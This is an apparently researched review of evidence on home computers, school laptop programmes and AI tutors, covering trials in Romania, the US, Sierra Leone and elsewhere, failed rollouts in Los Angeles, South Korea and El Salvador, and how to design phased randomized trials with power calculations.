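From 2004 the Romanian government gave low-income families vouchers worth 200 euros towards a computer. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010; journal version 2011) studied the 2008 round, when about 52,000 families applied and the budget covered some 35,000. Officials ranked the families by income and gave vouchers to those with monthly incomes of up to 62.58 lei (about $27) per person.

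A family on 62 lei per person got a voucher and a family on 63 lei did not, although the two were otherwise much alike. Comparing families just above and below such a cutoff, which economists call a *regression discontinuity* design, works almost like a lottery if families cannot choose their side. Romanian families could hardly have chosen theirs, since the cutoff depended on how many people applied and nobody knew it in advance. The researchers also found no suspicious cluster of families just below the cutoff.

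In spring 2009, researchers surveyed 3,354 of the families. Those who had won a voucher were over 50 percentage points more likely to own a computer, and their children used one for about three more hours a week. The children's grades in maths, Romanian and English were about a third of a standard deviation lower, but their scores on a test of computer skills and on Raven's matrices, the pattern test also used in Peru, were higher by a similar amount.

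The ministry had offered 530 free multimedia lessons, but only 9 percent of the surveyed families had any educational software installed, while 65 percent had games. Children whose families won a voucher were 14 percentage points more likely to play computer games every day and were less likely to read for pleasure.

About a third of the children had parents who set rules about homework, and a similar share had rules about computer use. Homework rules roughly halved the loss in grades without reducing the gain in computer skills. Computer rules reduced the gain in skills and did not improve grades. Protecting homework time may therefore work better than limiting computer use. But parents chose whether to set rules, and those who did may differ in other ways, so Malamud and Pop-Eleches call this result suggestive.

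A ministry could easily have missed the harm, because among families that got no voucher, children with a computer had better grades than children without one. The families that bought computers themselves were probably the ones whose children were already doing well.

#### North Carolina's home computers and broadband

*Scaling the Digital Divide* (Vigdor and Ladd, 2010) found a similar contrast in North Carolina, using state test records for pupils in grades 5 to 8 between 2000 and 2005. (The 2014 journal version adds Erika Martinez as an author.) Of the pupils who paid full price for school lunch, 92 percent had a computer at home, compared with 71 percent of those whose lunch was free or subsidised.

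Pupils with a home computer scored about 0.02 SD higher than similar pupils without one. But after pupils got a home computer, their scores fell by 0.010 to 0.013 SD relative to their own earlier results, and the loss persisted over the three years of follow-up.

Broadband reached different postcodes in different years, and the order had little to do with local incomes. Maths scores fell by 0.026 SD when the first providers arrived. When a postcode reached four or more providers, black pupils' scores fell by 0.03 to 0.04 SD in both maths and reading. Maths scores fell by nearly 0.03 SD among pupils on free or subsidised lunches and did not change among other pupils. Pupils also used computers for schoolwork less often as broadband spread. Vigdor and Ladd concluded that universal home access would widen achievement gaps.

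These losses are tiny. A fall of 0.013 SD moves an average pupil down by about half a percentile rank. Broadband also seemed to do more harm to pupils who had no home computer, which is hard to square with the idea that it distracted children at home. The researchers argue that its arrival persuaded more families to buy a computer, so the families still without one were a more disadvantaged group. That is plausible, but it leaves the link to distraction at home less direct than the headline result suggests.

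#### California's free computers

In *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, Fairlie and Robinson (2013) studied 1,123 pupils, mostly in grades 7 and 8, who had no computer at home. They used a lottery to give about half of them a refurbished computer in late autumn, and the others got theirs at the end of the school year. The 15 schools were poorer than the Californian average, and the pupils received no training.

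By the end of the year, 81 percent of the winners had a computer, against 26 percent of the others. The winners spent 2.5 more hours a week on computers than the others. They spent about 0.8 of those extra hours on schoolwork, 0.8 on games and 0.6 on social networking. They did as much homework as the others, and the researchers found no effect on grades, test scores, attendance or discipline.

This null result is narrow enough to be useful. In academic subjects, the interval for grades runs from −0.05 to 0.11 points on a four-point scale. The standard deviation of those grades is 1.36, so the largest loss the data allow is

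$$\frac{0.05}{1.36} \approx 0.04 \text{ SD}.$$

The Romanian loss was about eight times as large. Both programmes raised computer ownership by about the same amount, so a difference in ownership cannot explain the gap. One possible explanation is that some of the Romanian pupils seem to have cut back on homework, while the Californian pupils kept theirs up. The Californian pupils had also had their computers for less time when the researchers collected the results. North Carolina's losses of about 0.01 SD fall well within the Californian intervals for test scores (−0.15 to 0.05 in English and −0.16 to 0.04 in maths), so those two studies don't conflict.

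### Why equal access can widen a gap

In Romania, children used their new computers mostly for games, and in California, games and social networking took up more of the extra computer time than schoolwork did. Vigdor and Ladd had no data on play, but they suspected that it was crowding out study in North Carolina too. Malamud (2019) argues that children do not necessarily choose activities that build their skills, so parental supervision is important. Families differ in how much time and knowledge they have for supervision, so the same computer can help one child's schoolwork and harm another's. This would fit the results from Sweden, where devices may have lowered maths scores among pupils with less educated parents. It does not fit those from India, where poor households seem to have gained most from free laptops.

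An AI tutor might provide some of the supervision that a busy parent cannot, but a pupil has to read its replies, notice what is still unclear and put that into words. Pupils who are already doing well tend to be better at all of this.

Contractor and Reyes review two experiments with conflicting results on how much guidance helps. Hou and colleagues had 95 undergraduates revise unfamiliar material on construction engineering. Students given an AI assistant and a framework for writing prompts scored 0.86 SD higher on an unassisted test than those given only lecture slides, while students given the assistant alone scored 0.09 SD higher. Franco and colleagues found that students with either guided or unrestricted access did no better than a control group. The first result suggests that skill in writing prompts can matter a great deal, but it comes from a small group of adults.

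Direct evidence on what school pupils ask AI tutors for is still limited to narrow groups. For *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), researchers asked 106 German ninth-graders to choose their goals before a maths session with a chatbot, from options that included finished solutions and hints without answers. This is a good way to study the gap in use, but the pupils all attended a Gymnasium, the academic type of German secondary school, so the weakest pupils of that age were probably not among them.

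Supervised practice software has sometimes helped both weak and strong pupils, as it did in Uttar Pradesh, where a supervisor protected the weekly practice time.

### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

The trial that Google and Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone in late 2025 closed most of the gap in access, and teachers supervised all use. Pupils who started ahead still gained the most.

The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. Half of the classes in each school and grade received Gemini by lottery. All the teachers had the same one-day training before the lottery, so the comparison teachers also knew the method.

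For eight weeks, the chosen classes were to spend two of their four weekly maths periods on Guided Learning, the Gemini mode that mainly asks questions. The teacher introduced the lesson's aims and wrote starter prompts. Pupils then worked in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, and the class discussed what it had learned. The comparison classes had the same number of maths lessons, so the programme, unlike the after-school sessions in Nigeria, added no teaching time. An independent firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Half the questions covered that term's topics and half broader maths.

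Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 SD ahead (interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The estimated gain from completing the planned 12 hours was 0.38 SD. Google and Fab AI also describe the overall gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress in eight weeks, which implies that pupils in comparable countries normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a whole year.

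The estimated gain depends somewhat on the method. By chance, the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind the others, and the main estimate adjusts for this. Without that adjustment, the gain is 0.216 SD with a standard error of 0.137, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for starting scores is standard and sensible here, and comparing each group's progress gives a larger gain of 0.317 SD. The programme probably worked, but the true effect could be anywhere from a tenth of the headline figure to nearly twice that figure.

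#### The pupils who started ahead

For each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score, the effect of the Gemini lessons was 0.195 SD larger (interval 0.074 to 0.315). The estimated effect is

$$0.250 + 0.195 \times \text{starting score},$$

which gives 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one unit above average and 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one unit below.

By the same figures, two pupils who started 1 SD apart finished about 0.19 SD apart in the comparison classes and about 0.38 SD apart (0.19 + 0.195) in the Gemini classes, about twice as far. The gap shrank in the comparison classes partly because test scores are noisy, so pupils who did unusually well on the first test tended to score lower on the second.

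Everyone in a class had the same timetable, so the gap was probably more in how much pupils benefited than in their access. It is hard to say more because pupils worked in pairs on shared devices, and the researchers could not link conversations to individual test results. Nine teachers told the researchers that they paired a strong pupil with a weaker one. The stronger partner may have done more of the thinking, although teachers had instructions to swap the roles each lesson.

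The effect also differed by grade. In grade 8 it was about 0.35 SD. In grade 7 it was −0.08 SD, and the published standard error of 0.037 makes that a significant loss. That standard error is hard to believe. Grade 7 supplied only 16 of the 48 classes, so its estimate should be less precise than the overall one, with a standard error nearer

$$0.115 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 0.20.$$

The usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty when there are few classes. The evidence that the programme harmed grade 7 students is therefore weak, but so is the evidence that it helped them. A ministry should not assume that the average effect applies to both grades.

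Google and Fab AI acknowledged the widening gap and wrote that larger gains for pupils who start behind "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities". They suspect that the main barriers are motivation, reading and familiarity with computers.

### Giving the AI to the tutor

A school can also give the AI to the adult instead of the pupil. Tutor CoPilot, built by Stanford researchers, suggests what a human tutor could say next during an online session. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils from under-served communities. Pupils whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. Among pupils of lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points.

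Tutors who had the system asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Good tutors already do this, which probably explains why their pupils gained less from the system. It cost about $20 per tutor a year.

The Sierra Leone and Tutor CoPilot results concern different gaps. Tutor CoPilot narrowed the gap between pupils with good tutors and pupils with weak ones, but Wang and colleagues' headline result doesn't show whether strong or weak pupils gained more. Narrowing the gap between tutors matters for equity mainly if poorer pupils tend to get the less skilled ones. The trial measured mastery of a lesson's topic, so it doesn't show how much pupils would remember for an exam.

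The contrast still suggests a reason why different people gained. In Sierra Leone, the benefit depended on how well a 13-year-old could use Gemini's questions. With Tutor CoPilot, an adult read each suggestion and decided whether it suited the child. Some tutors complained that suggestions were wrong for the pupil's grade, so this check was needed.

### Language, sex, disability and connections

Eleven teachers in the Sierra Leone focus groups said that poor reading and writing held pupils back in the Gemini lessons. Pupils misspelled questions they were copying from the board, and some struggled with Gemini's long replies. But the test results show no sign that better readers gained more: the estimated difference is −0.03 SD for each standard deviation of reading score, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.09. Pairing may have hidden the problem, because a weak reader could rely on a partner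 or call the teacher over, which wouldn't be possible when working alone at home.

One teacher saw Gemini explain the laws of indices in Krio, which most Sierra Leoneans speak. Two teachers suggested having the AI speak its replies to pupils who read poorly, but in a classroom those pupils would need headphones.

Girls in the comparison classes finished 0.32 SD behind boys who had started with the same maths score. The Gemini lessons raised girls' scores by 0.08 SD more than boys', which would close about a quarter of that gap, but the interval (−0.10 to 0.27) includes zero. Some families in India may have sold their daughters' free laptops, which keeping tablets at school would prevent. In North Carolina, the spread of broadband lowered boys' reading scores by 0.03 SD and left girls' scores unchanged.

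Google and Fab AI give no separate results for pupils with disabilities, so their trial offers no evidence on how much these pupils learn from an AI tutor. New York's exemption for assistive technology is still reasonable as a matter of access. The effect on learning probably differs by disability. Spoken replies, for example, could help a pupil with dyslexia but would be useless to a deaf pupil.

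Nine teachers described losing the internet or power during lessons. Each school had a full-time monitor who charged the devices and dealt with faults, and several teachers said they relied on this help. Without monitors, the schools with the worst connections would probably lose the most lessons, and many of those schools serve the poorest pupils.

The trial also gave every class Gemini's stronger Pro model with the tutoring mode locked on. Families who rely on free accounts may reach a usage limit or get a weaker model, and they can switch the tutoring mode off. Richer families can pay for higher limits or a stronger model. The trial did not compare models, so it is unclear how much these differences affect learning, though the Turkish results suggest that whether a chatbot gives away answers can matter a great deal. A school that supplies a well-configured tutor removes this gap during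 lessons, but not at home.

### Why subgroup results rarely settle the matter

Comparing the effects on two groups takes far more pupils than measuring one average effect. Suppose a trial measures the average effect with a standard error of 0.05 SD, and half its pupils are girls. Each sex supplies half the data, so the standard error for each is 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07. The standard error of the difference between them is

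$$\sqrt{0.07^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 0.10,$$

twice that of the average. Such a trial could detect an average gain of 0.10 SD. It could detect a difference between boys and girls only if that difference were about 0.20 SD, twice the size of the whole effect. Getting the standard error of the difference down to 0.05 would take four times as many pupils.

In the Californian experiment, Fairlie and Robinson asked pupils at the start whether they had a curfew and whether their parents had rules about television, both as signs of supervision at home. The effect of a free computer on maths was 0.17 SD higher for pupils with a curfew than for those without (standard error 0.14), but 0.15 SD lower for pupils with television rules than for those without (standard error 0.12). These differences have opposite signs, and both could easily be chance. The researchers correctly reported no evidence that supervision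 mattered. But the confidence interval for curfews runs up to 0.44 SD, so the data are also consistent with a protective effect as large as the one that homework rules appeared to have in Romania.

Researchers who check many groups will also find some differences by chance. The extra gain for strong starters in Sierra Leone is less open to this objection than most. Its p-value is 0.002, or 0.01 when multiplied by five to account for the five characteristics that the trial examined (starting maths score, reading, sex, age and grade).

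That comparison was also unusually precise because strong and weak pupils sat in the same classrooms, so anything that affected a whole class, such as a good teacher or a week without power, affected both groups. Comparisons between grades, or between schools with good and bad connections, lack this advantage. Their precision depends on the number of classes or schools, and most AI tutor trials have few.

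Google and Fab AI are running a series of similar trials in different countries. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2026) registers one on science scores in Indian junior schools, which was under way in August. If all the trials report in the same way how the effect varies with pupils' starting scores, pooling the results would show, as a single trial cannot, whether the pattern in Sierra Leone comes from the tool or is specific to those 12 schools.

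## What goes wrong when governments and districts deliver at scale

Honduran pupils used their laptops in lessons and learned no more than pupils with textbooks, so their results are evidence about laptops as a replacement for textbooks. The laptops that the US government bought for Iraq never reached a child. This was an *implementation failure*, meaning that pupils never got what the programme promised, so nobody can tell whether it would have helped them.

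Officials and critics easily confuse technology that teaches badly with technology that never became part of lessons, because both end with flat test scores and a cancelled contract. A district with the first problem should find a better AI tutor, but a district with the second would probably be just as disappointed with a better one. Some programmes, including Peru's, have both problems.

### The Los Angeles iPads

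In 2013 the Los Angeles Unified School District promised every pupil an iPad. MacRumors' *L.A. School District Cancels iPad Pearson Curriculum, Asks Apple for Refund* (2015) describes a first phase that put 35,000 iPads in 47 schools under a $30 million agreement with Apple. The district planned to extend this to all 640,000 pupils for $1.3 billion, or about $2,000 each. The first phase was supposed to be a pilot, but the district planned the full programme before it had any results.

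The iPads came with a digital curriculum that the publisher, Pearson, had not finished when the district signed the contract. Within weeks, about 300 pupils at Roosevelt High School deleted a settings profile from their iPads, which let them get around the district's web filter. In response, the district stopped pupils from taking the devices home.

EdSurge's *LA Unified Close to $6M Settlement With Apple and Pearson* (2015) cites an evaluation by the American Institutes for Research, which found that use of the Pearson curriculum "was generally low". The district cancelled the $1.3 billion contract in December 2014. An FBI investigation into how the district had awarded its contracts ended without charges.

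In April 2015 the district also stopped buying iPads with Pearson courses on them and asked for a refund, complaining that most pupils still could not open the courses. By then it had paid Apple almost $73.7 million for 120,400 of these iPads (Molnar, 2015, *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula*). Pearson admitted "challenges with the initial adoption" but stood by its work. That October it agreed to pay the district $6.45 million (Herold, 2015, *Pearson to Pay L.A. Schools $6.5 Million Over Botched Digital Curriculum*). This was less than 9 percent of what the district had spent on the iPads, which it kept.

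*Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) attributes the failure of the Los Angeles programme to the slow rollout, low uptake in classrooms, a lack of teacher training and the FBI investigation. Too few pupils used Pearson's curriculum for Los Angeles to find out whether it was any good.

### "Ed", the Los Angeles chatbot

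Ten years later the same district bought software that families could open on devices they already had. The supplier was AllHere, a start-up founded in 2016 to reduce school absences with automated text messages. It moved into chatbots in 2021, according to the AI Incident Database, and in June 2023 it signed a contract with Los Angeles worth up to $6 million over five years. The company's experience was still mostly in attendance messages when the district gave it one of the most ambitious AI projects in American schools.

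The chatbot, Ed, appeared in March 2024. EdWeek Market Brief's *Lessons for Ed-Tech Companies in LAUSD’s Far-Reaching AI Experiment* describes a 24-hour assistant that would tell pupils and parents about grades, attendance and bus times and point them to learning resources. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, promised much more, saying Ed would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before" (Education Week, 2024).

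In June 2024 AllHere, which developed the Ed chatbot for the Los Angeles school district, ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff, and its chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left. The district switched the chatbot off three months after unveiling it, having paid $3 million, according to Government Technology's *LAUSD Shutters New AI Chatbot As Developer Goes Out of Business*. The district owned Ed and kept the rest of the service running, but it told LAist that the chatbot could return only when people were again available to supervise it. The people who had supervised it worked for AllHere.

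A whistleblower from the company had meanwhile raised concerns about how it handled pupils' data. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, accusing her of defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. According to EdWeek Market Brief (2024), they allege that she named as customers several districts that had never had a contract with AllHere. Los Angeles said it had known of no red flags. If AllHere made the same claims to the district, a few calls to the supposed customers would have shown that the claims were false.

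In February 2026, when the chatbot was no longer in use, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and the Los Angeles Times linked the search to the AllHere contract. He resigned in June. He denies any wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him with a crime when he left.

Ed's collapse is weak evidence against AI tutors, because the chatbot was mainly an information service and closed before anyone could have measured its effect on learning. It is much better evidence of the risk of depending on a small company. The iPad programme fell apart over about two years, while Ed shut down within days of the furloughs.

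### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's programme was far larger, and its suppliers were established textbook publishers. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government planned to introduce digital textbooks from March 2025 that would use AI to adapt lessons to each pupil. It also planned to give every pupil a device, improve school networks and spend about $760 million over three years on teacher training.

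Before Korea launched its AI textbooks, teachers objected that they would have to become facilitators, guiding pupils' work instead of explaining the material themselves, and would need strong digital skills. According to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025), the ministry responded by dropping the planned textbooks for Korean and home economics and delaying those for science and social studies until 2027.

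After President Yoon tried to impose martial law in December 2024 and parliament impeached him, the government in January turned compulsory adoption of the AI textbooks into a one-year voluntary trial, but kept the March launch date. A week before term began, a teachers' union held a press conference on the textbooks amid claims that regions where fewer than 15 percent of schools adopted them would lose special grants. The ministry denied the claims, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?*.

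About 37 percent of schools signed up for the first semester. Local politics seems to have influenced the choice. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reported that 98 percent of schools in conservative Daegu, where three-quarters of voters had backed Yoon, used an AI textbook in at least one subject, compared with 8 percent in more liberal Sejong. This makes the programme hard to evaluate, because schools that used the textbooks also differed from the others in other ways.

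Many pupils and teachers disliked the products. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* lists software glitches, factual errors, pupils who struggled to concentrate on the screen, and teachers whose workload rose despite a government promise to reduce it. Privacy International is a campaign group critical of such systems, and complaints do not show how common the faults were. Still, the complaints suggest that the software was partly to blame and that better training alone would not have rescued the programme.

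Lee Jae Myung, who had promised to reverse the policy, then won the presidential election. On 4 August 2025, five months after the launch, the National Assembly voted to strip the textbooks of their legal status. Schools could still use them as supplementary "teaching material", but the state would no longer help pay for them. The Asia Business Daily, in *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*, expected the adoption rate to fall to 2 or 3 percent in the next semester. The government had spent over 1.2 trillion won (about £650 million) and publishers another 800 billion. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, reported that publishers were warning of layoffs.

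South Korea did much of what critics of laptop programmes recommend, tying its AI textbooks to the curriculum and budgeting generously for training. But the training budget ran to 2026 and the textbooks arrived in March 2025, so many teachers were probably still waiting for training when they had to decide whether to use them. The law changed after one semester, too early to tell whether pupils were learning more.

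### El Salvador's national programme

Governments have since kept signing large contracts. Singer (2026), a New York Times journalist, describes a race in which the United Arab Emirates arranged Microsoft AI tools for more than 200,000 pupils and teachers and Kazakhstan arranged ChatGPT for 165,000 educators. The largest deal she mentions is in El Salvador.

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, announced that it would put its chatbot Grok in more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador within two years and tutor over a million pupils (xAI, 2025). Musk promised to bring Grok "to every student in El Salvador". The announcement included no plan for measuring whether pupils learned more, although President Nayib Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation".

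Bukele's government was already running a wider school reform that included AI tutors. According to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), it started with ten schools in 2024 and grew to a pilot in 171. Alongside ordinary lessons, pupils use a platform where an AI tutor sets exercises, answers questions and adjusts the work to their level. The reform also includes teacher training, support for head teachers, new materials and better internet connections. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists Grok, Kira Learning and a firm called I Hate Flying Bugs as suppliers of the AI tools.

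#### The pilot's test scores

In June 2026, a little over a year into the pilot, 1,198 pupils in the participating schools took PISA for Schools, a test whose scores can be compared with those from PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. Bukele announced in September that the pupils' results in reading, maths and science were comparable with the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden.

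Days later President Bukele said that the results did not represent the national average and that the government had not chosen the 171 schools at random. It had picked schools with suitable buildings and internet connections whose staff and families were willing to take part. Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a selection effect. If all 171 schools took part in the test, they averaged seven pupils each, so it also matters how each school's pupils were picked.

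The national results came out on 8 September. They were 346 points in maths, 366 in reading and 385 in science, with gains since 2022 of 3, 2 and 12 points. (El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) prints the maths and science scores the other way round, which does not fit the country's 2022 scores of 343 and 373.) Germany averaged 475 in maths in 2022. One SD on the PISA scale is about 100 points, so a group of Salvadoran pupils who match Germany are ahead of their own country by about

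$$\frac{475 - 346}{100} \approx 1.3 \text{ SD}.$$

Even in the supervised Khan Academy programme in Uttar Pradesh, students gained only about half a standard deviation, so El Salvador's pilot would have needed nearly three times that gain to explain the whole gap. Most of the gap therefore probably existed before the AI tutors arrived, and a single test in June 2026 cannot show how much the pilot added.

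The results are even less useful as evidence about Grok, because the pilot must have begun around spring 2025, months before xAI announced its agreement, and at least two other companies supplied AI tools. Bukele says that the gains should not be credited to AI tutors alone, and the government also reported that teacher attendance rose. El Salvador in English (2026) reports that he acknowledged that separating the effects of the tutors, attendance, motivation and training would require a different kind of study.

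#### Expansion

The programme had reached more than 1,000 schools by September 2026, and Bukele said it would be in every public school within 18 months. He argues that the government can reproduce the pilot's conditions by installing connections, improving buildings and training teachers. He may be right, but the pilot schools were the ones that already had these things. The remaining schools will need more work before pupils can use a tutor, and their staff may be less enthusiastic.

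Funding tied to results gives the expansion a safeguard that most laptop programmes lacked. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a $501 million loan for digital learning, teaching and school management in El Salvador, covering grades 2 to 11 until 2031. The Bank pays out the money as the country makes progress in learning, uses technology effectively and strengthens its institutions. This gives the government a financial reason to notice when pupils are not learning. But scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the programme, as the national science score did before most schools had joined, so progress alone does not show that the tutors work.

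### Estonia, England and Miami-Dade

Estonia's AI Leap started in September 2025, with a plan to give AI tools to about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and to train some 3,000 teachers. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* names OpenAI as the supplier, with a version of ChatGPT made for secondary schools. Because the launch is national and covers the same grades everywhere, few schools are left without the tools to serve as a comparison group. Researchers can compare pupils with earlier year groups, but the earlier pupils could use ordinary chatbots at home, so the difference would show the effect of the school programme and not of AI in general.

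England is moving more slowly. In January 2026 the Department for Education said it would develop AI tutoring tools with teachers, test them in secondary schools and make them available by the end of 2027. It expects the tools to help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in years 9 to 11 (ages 13 to 16) each year. The timetable leaves time for evidence to affect the design, but the Education Endowment Foundation's trials of whether pupils come to rely on AI are due in spring and summer 2027, so their results may come only shortly before the tools are released.

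By 2025 Miami-Dade had given Google's Gemini to its 105,000 high school pupils, after training more than 1,000 teachers and other staff. That is roughly one trained adult for every 100 pupils. Since a high school pupil typically has about six teachers, many pupils probably had Gemini in classes whose teacher had no training in it. In 2025–26 Accelerate paid for independent evaluations of other companies' tools, covering about 21,000 pupils in 14 states. In September 2026 it promised to publish every result, including disappointing ones.

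### Which problems remain when there is nothing to ship

Where pupils already have devices, districts can introduce an AI tutor without delivering tablets, so theft, breakage and slow deliveries become smaller problems. The other causes of failure in these cases mostly remain, and some get worse.

#### Buying first and testing later

Los Angeles could not hand out 640,000 iPads at once, which limited the damage because the district cancelled before most pupils had one. But a district can give every pupil access to a chatbot on the same day. If the chatbot does harm, as unrestricted GPT-4 did in the Turkish high school, every pupil is exposed before the first exam. Starting all schools at once also rules out the comparison between early and late schools that researchers used to study laptops in Sweden.

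Olsen and Thomas point out that governments have usually expanded educational technology based on the number of devices delivered or users reached. They cite a 2023 review by an international panel of experts that listed devices and platforms without changes to teaching and curriculum among its "Bad Buys". Governments will be even more tempted to rely on user numbers with AI tutors, because the software counts users automatically. Judged by user numbers, Khanmigo was a success in Tennessee, although most pupils there ignored it.

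El Salvador's expansion from ten schools to 171 and then to more than 1,000 is at least gradual. If the government had chosen by lottery among the schools that were ready, it would now know much more about the programme's effects.

#### Deadlines and sponsors

South Korea kept its March 2025 launch date through an impeachment, and El Salvador has given itself 18 months to reach every school. Teachers need time to rewrite lessons, and no supplier can speed that up, though such dates look achievable because software logins take minutes to create. Officials may know this, since Olsen and Thomas describe a study of decision-makers in South and Southeast Asia, many of whom wanted more time, expertise and useful evidence while facing political and commercial pressure to adopt AI quickly.

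A leader who personally promotes a programme also puts it at risk. Korean schools used the AI textbooks more where local support for Yoon was stronger, and parliament ended the books' status as official textbooks soon after he lost office. In Los Angeles, the public came to see the chatbot Ed as Carvalho's project. Both programmes might have been more secure if teachers had asked for them, but neither had time to win many teachers over.

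#### Training teachers

Too little preparation hurt the iPad programme, but South Korea's textbooks failed despite a large training budget. Training probably matters more for an AI tutor than for a tablet, because the teacher has to decide when pupils should use it and check whether they are thinking. But training does not guarantee success, as Colombia's computer programme showed.

#### Upkeep and suppliers

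Laptop programmes need a budget for repairs, and AI tutors need one for subscriptions, which schools must renew every year. Laptops may keep working for several years after a government stops paying for them, but access to an AI tutor ends when the payments do. When South Korea withdrew its funding for AI textbooks, schools that wanted to keep them suddenly had to find the money themselves.

The licence may still be a small part of the bill, so a government that budgets only for the licence could leave out most of the cost. El Salvador's loan comes to about $1,000 for each of the 500,000 pupils the reform aims to reach. Khanmigo's licence in Tennessee cost about $15 a year, or $75 over five years, which would be less than 8 percent of that amount. The rest would have to cover connections, devices, training and everything else in the reform.

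Supplier failure is the clearest example of a problem that is worse with AI tutors than with laptops. Los Angeles pupils still had working iPads after the district's dispute with Apple and Pearson, but the AllHere chatbot stopped when the company ran out of money. A large company is less likely to go bankrupt, but it can still change its prices, replace the model behind a tutor or stop prioritising schools. The remedies are mostly contractual, so the district has to negotiate them before it signs.

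#### Stopping

Software is also easier to withdraw than hardware. Los Angeles needed years and a legal settlement to get out of its iPad programme, but in September 2026 it blocked generative AI on every district device by changing its filter. A district that notices harm from an AI tutor can switch it off the same day. This also makes it easier to give up too soon, before teachers have learned to use a tutor and before a trial could detect a gain of 0.05 or 0.10 SD. South Korea ended the official status of its AI textbooks after one semester, while the maths gains in Mooresville took several years to appear.

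## How to test an AI tutor before and during a rollout

El Salvador still cannot say how much its AI tutors have helped because it never delayed them in a comparable group of schools. No government can connect every school and train every teacher at once, so some schools have to start later. If a lottery sets the order, results from the schools still waiting show what would have happened without the tutor.

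### Letting a lottery set the order

In a *randomized phase-in*, a lottery decides which schools start first. Suppose 200 schools have good enough internet and want an AI tutor. The district draws 100 to begin this September and promises the other 100 that they will begin next September. Students at all 200 take the same tests in the spring, and the gap in average scores between the groups measures the effect of a year with the tutor. Because only willing schools enter the lottery, both groups are equally keen on average, unlike in Catalonia, where volunteers were compared with everyone else.

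The late group is easy to lose. Peru gave laptops to the first trial's comparison schools as soon as that study ended, and an AI tutor can leak faster, since a head teacher can open accounts in an afternoon. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for people designing trials, shows what leaks cost. If a share $c$ of the early group and a share $s$ of the late group use the tool, the smallest effect the trial can detect grows by a factor of $1/(c-s)$, and the sample it needs grows by the square of that. With 80 percent use in the early schools and 30 percent in the late ones, the trial needs

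$$\frac{1}{(0.8-0.3)^2} = 4$$

times as many pupils as it would with full use in one group and none in the other.

The district can prevent much of this by withholding the late schools' licences until pupils have sat the last test, and by putting the start date in writing so that head teachers have less reason to seek early access. It can also give the late schools something else in the meantime. If half the schools start with a maths tutor and the other half with a writing tutor, each half is the comparison group for the other, as long as the maths tutor doesn't improve writing.

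Pupils in the late schools will still use ordinary chatbots on their phones. That doesn't spoil the trial, because they would do so without the programme, and the district wants to know what its tutor adds to that. But the district should ask pupils in both groups about their chatbot use, since that affects how far the result applies elsewhere.

In a phased rollout, the district loses its comparison group when the late schools start using the tutor. A one-year comparison may be too short, since Mooresville's gains took several years to appear. The district can have a smaller set of schools wait two or three years. It can also keep tracking pupils who left the late schools before the tutor arrived and use them as a comparison group.

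### How many schools a trial needs

For a lottery among schools, J-PAL's formula for the smallest detectable effect is

$$\text{MDE} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{P(1-P)} \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \times \bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

MDE is the *minimum detectable effect*, the true effect that the trial would have an 80 percent chance of finding statistically significant. $P$ is the share of schools that get the tutor, $N$ the number of pupils tested, $m$ the number tested per school, and $\rho$ the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. $\sigma^2$ is the variation that remains after adjusting for pupils' earlier scores. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 percent significance test, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance.

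Take 100 schools with 60 tested pupils each, half of them with the tutor, an intraclass correlation of 0.15, and earlier scores that explain half the variation, so that $\sigma^2 = 0.5$:

$$2.8\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.5}{6{,}000} \times (1 + 59 \times 0.15)} = 2.8 \times 0.0573 \approx 0.16 \text{ SD}.$$

The smallest effect a 100-school trial could reliably detect, 0.16 SD, is about twice what Khanmigo achieved in Tennessee. Detecting 0.07 SD, the middle of the Tennessee range, would take $(0.16/0.07)^2$, or about 5.25, times as many schools, for a total of about 525. Few American districts have that many.

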